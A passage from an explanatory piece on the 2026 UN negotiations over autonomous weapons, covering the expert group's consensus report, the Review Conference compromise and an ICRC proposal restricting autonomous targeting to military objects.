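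Delegates also disagreed about whether the phrase adds anything to existing law. The chair moved it from the part of the draft on existing obligations to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The move suggests that the phrase creates a new duty. Türkiye's delegate, however, said in comments on the final report that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript.

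The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting for the November conference (transcript in United Nations, 2026). The report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes that weakened it, and the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those references would have mattered for directives, because a commander can't responsibly sign for a machine whose behaviour he can't predict, and an inquiry can't compare the directive with the attack unless the machine keeps a record. An army can still require predictability and traceability in its own weapons.

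The convention's Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise that gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The convention works by consensus, and ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding text. In the meantime, existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon.

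Negotiators could narrow the problem considerably by adopting a proposal from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In a working paper for the expert group's last session, the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military "by nature". A tank is military by nature, but a bridge or a farmer's lorry is normally civilian and becomes a military objective only because of where it is or how an army uses it. Under that rule the drones could attack the tanks, but a person would have to decide about the bridge and the lorry that soldiers had borrowed. The drones could still misidentify the bus, but they would no longer have the authority to decide, from the commander's purpose, that a civilian object had become a target. When a drone makes that kind of decision, it is hardest to find a person who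 can be held responsible.
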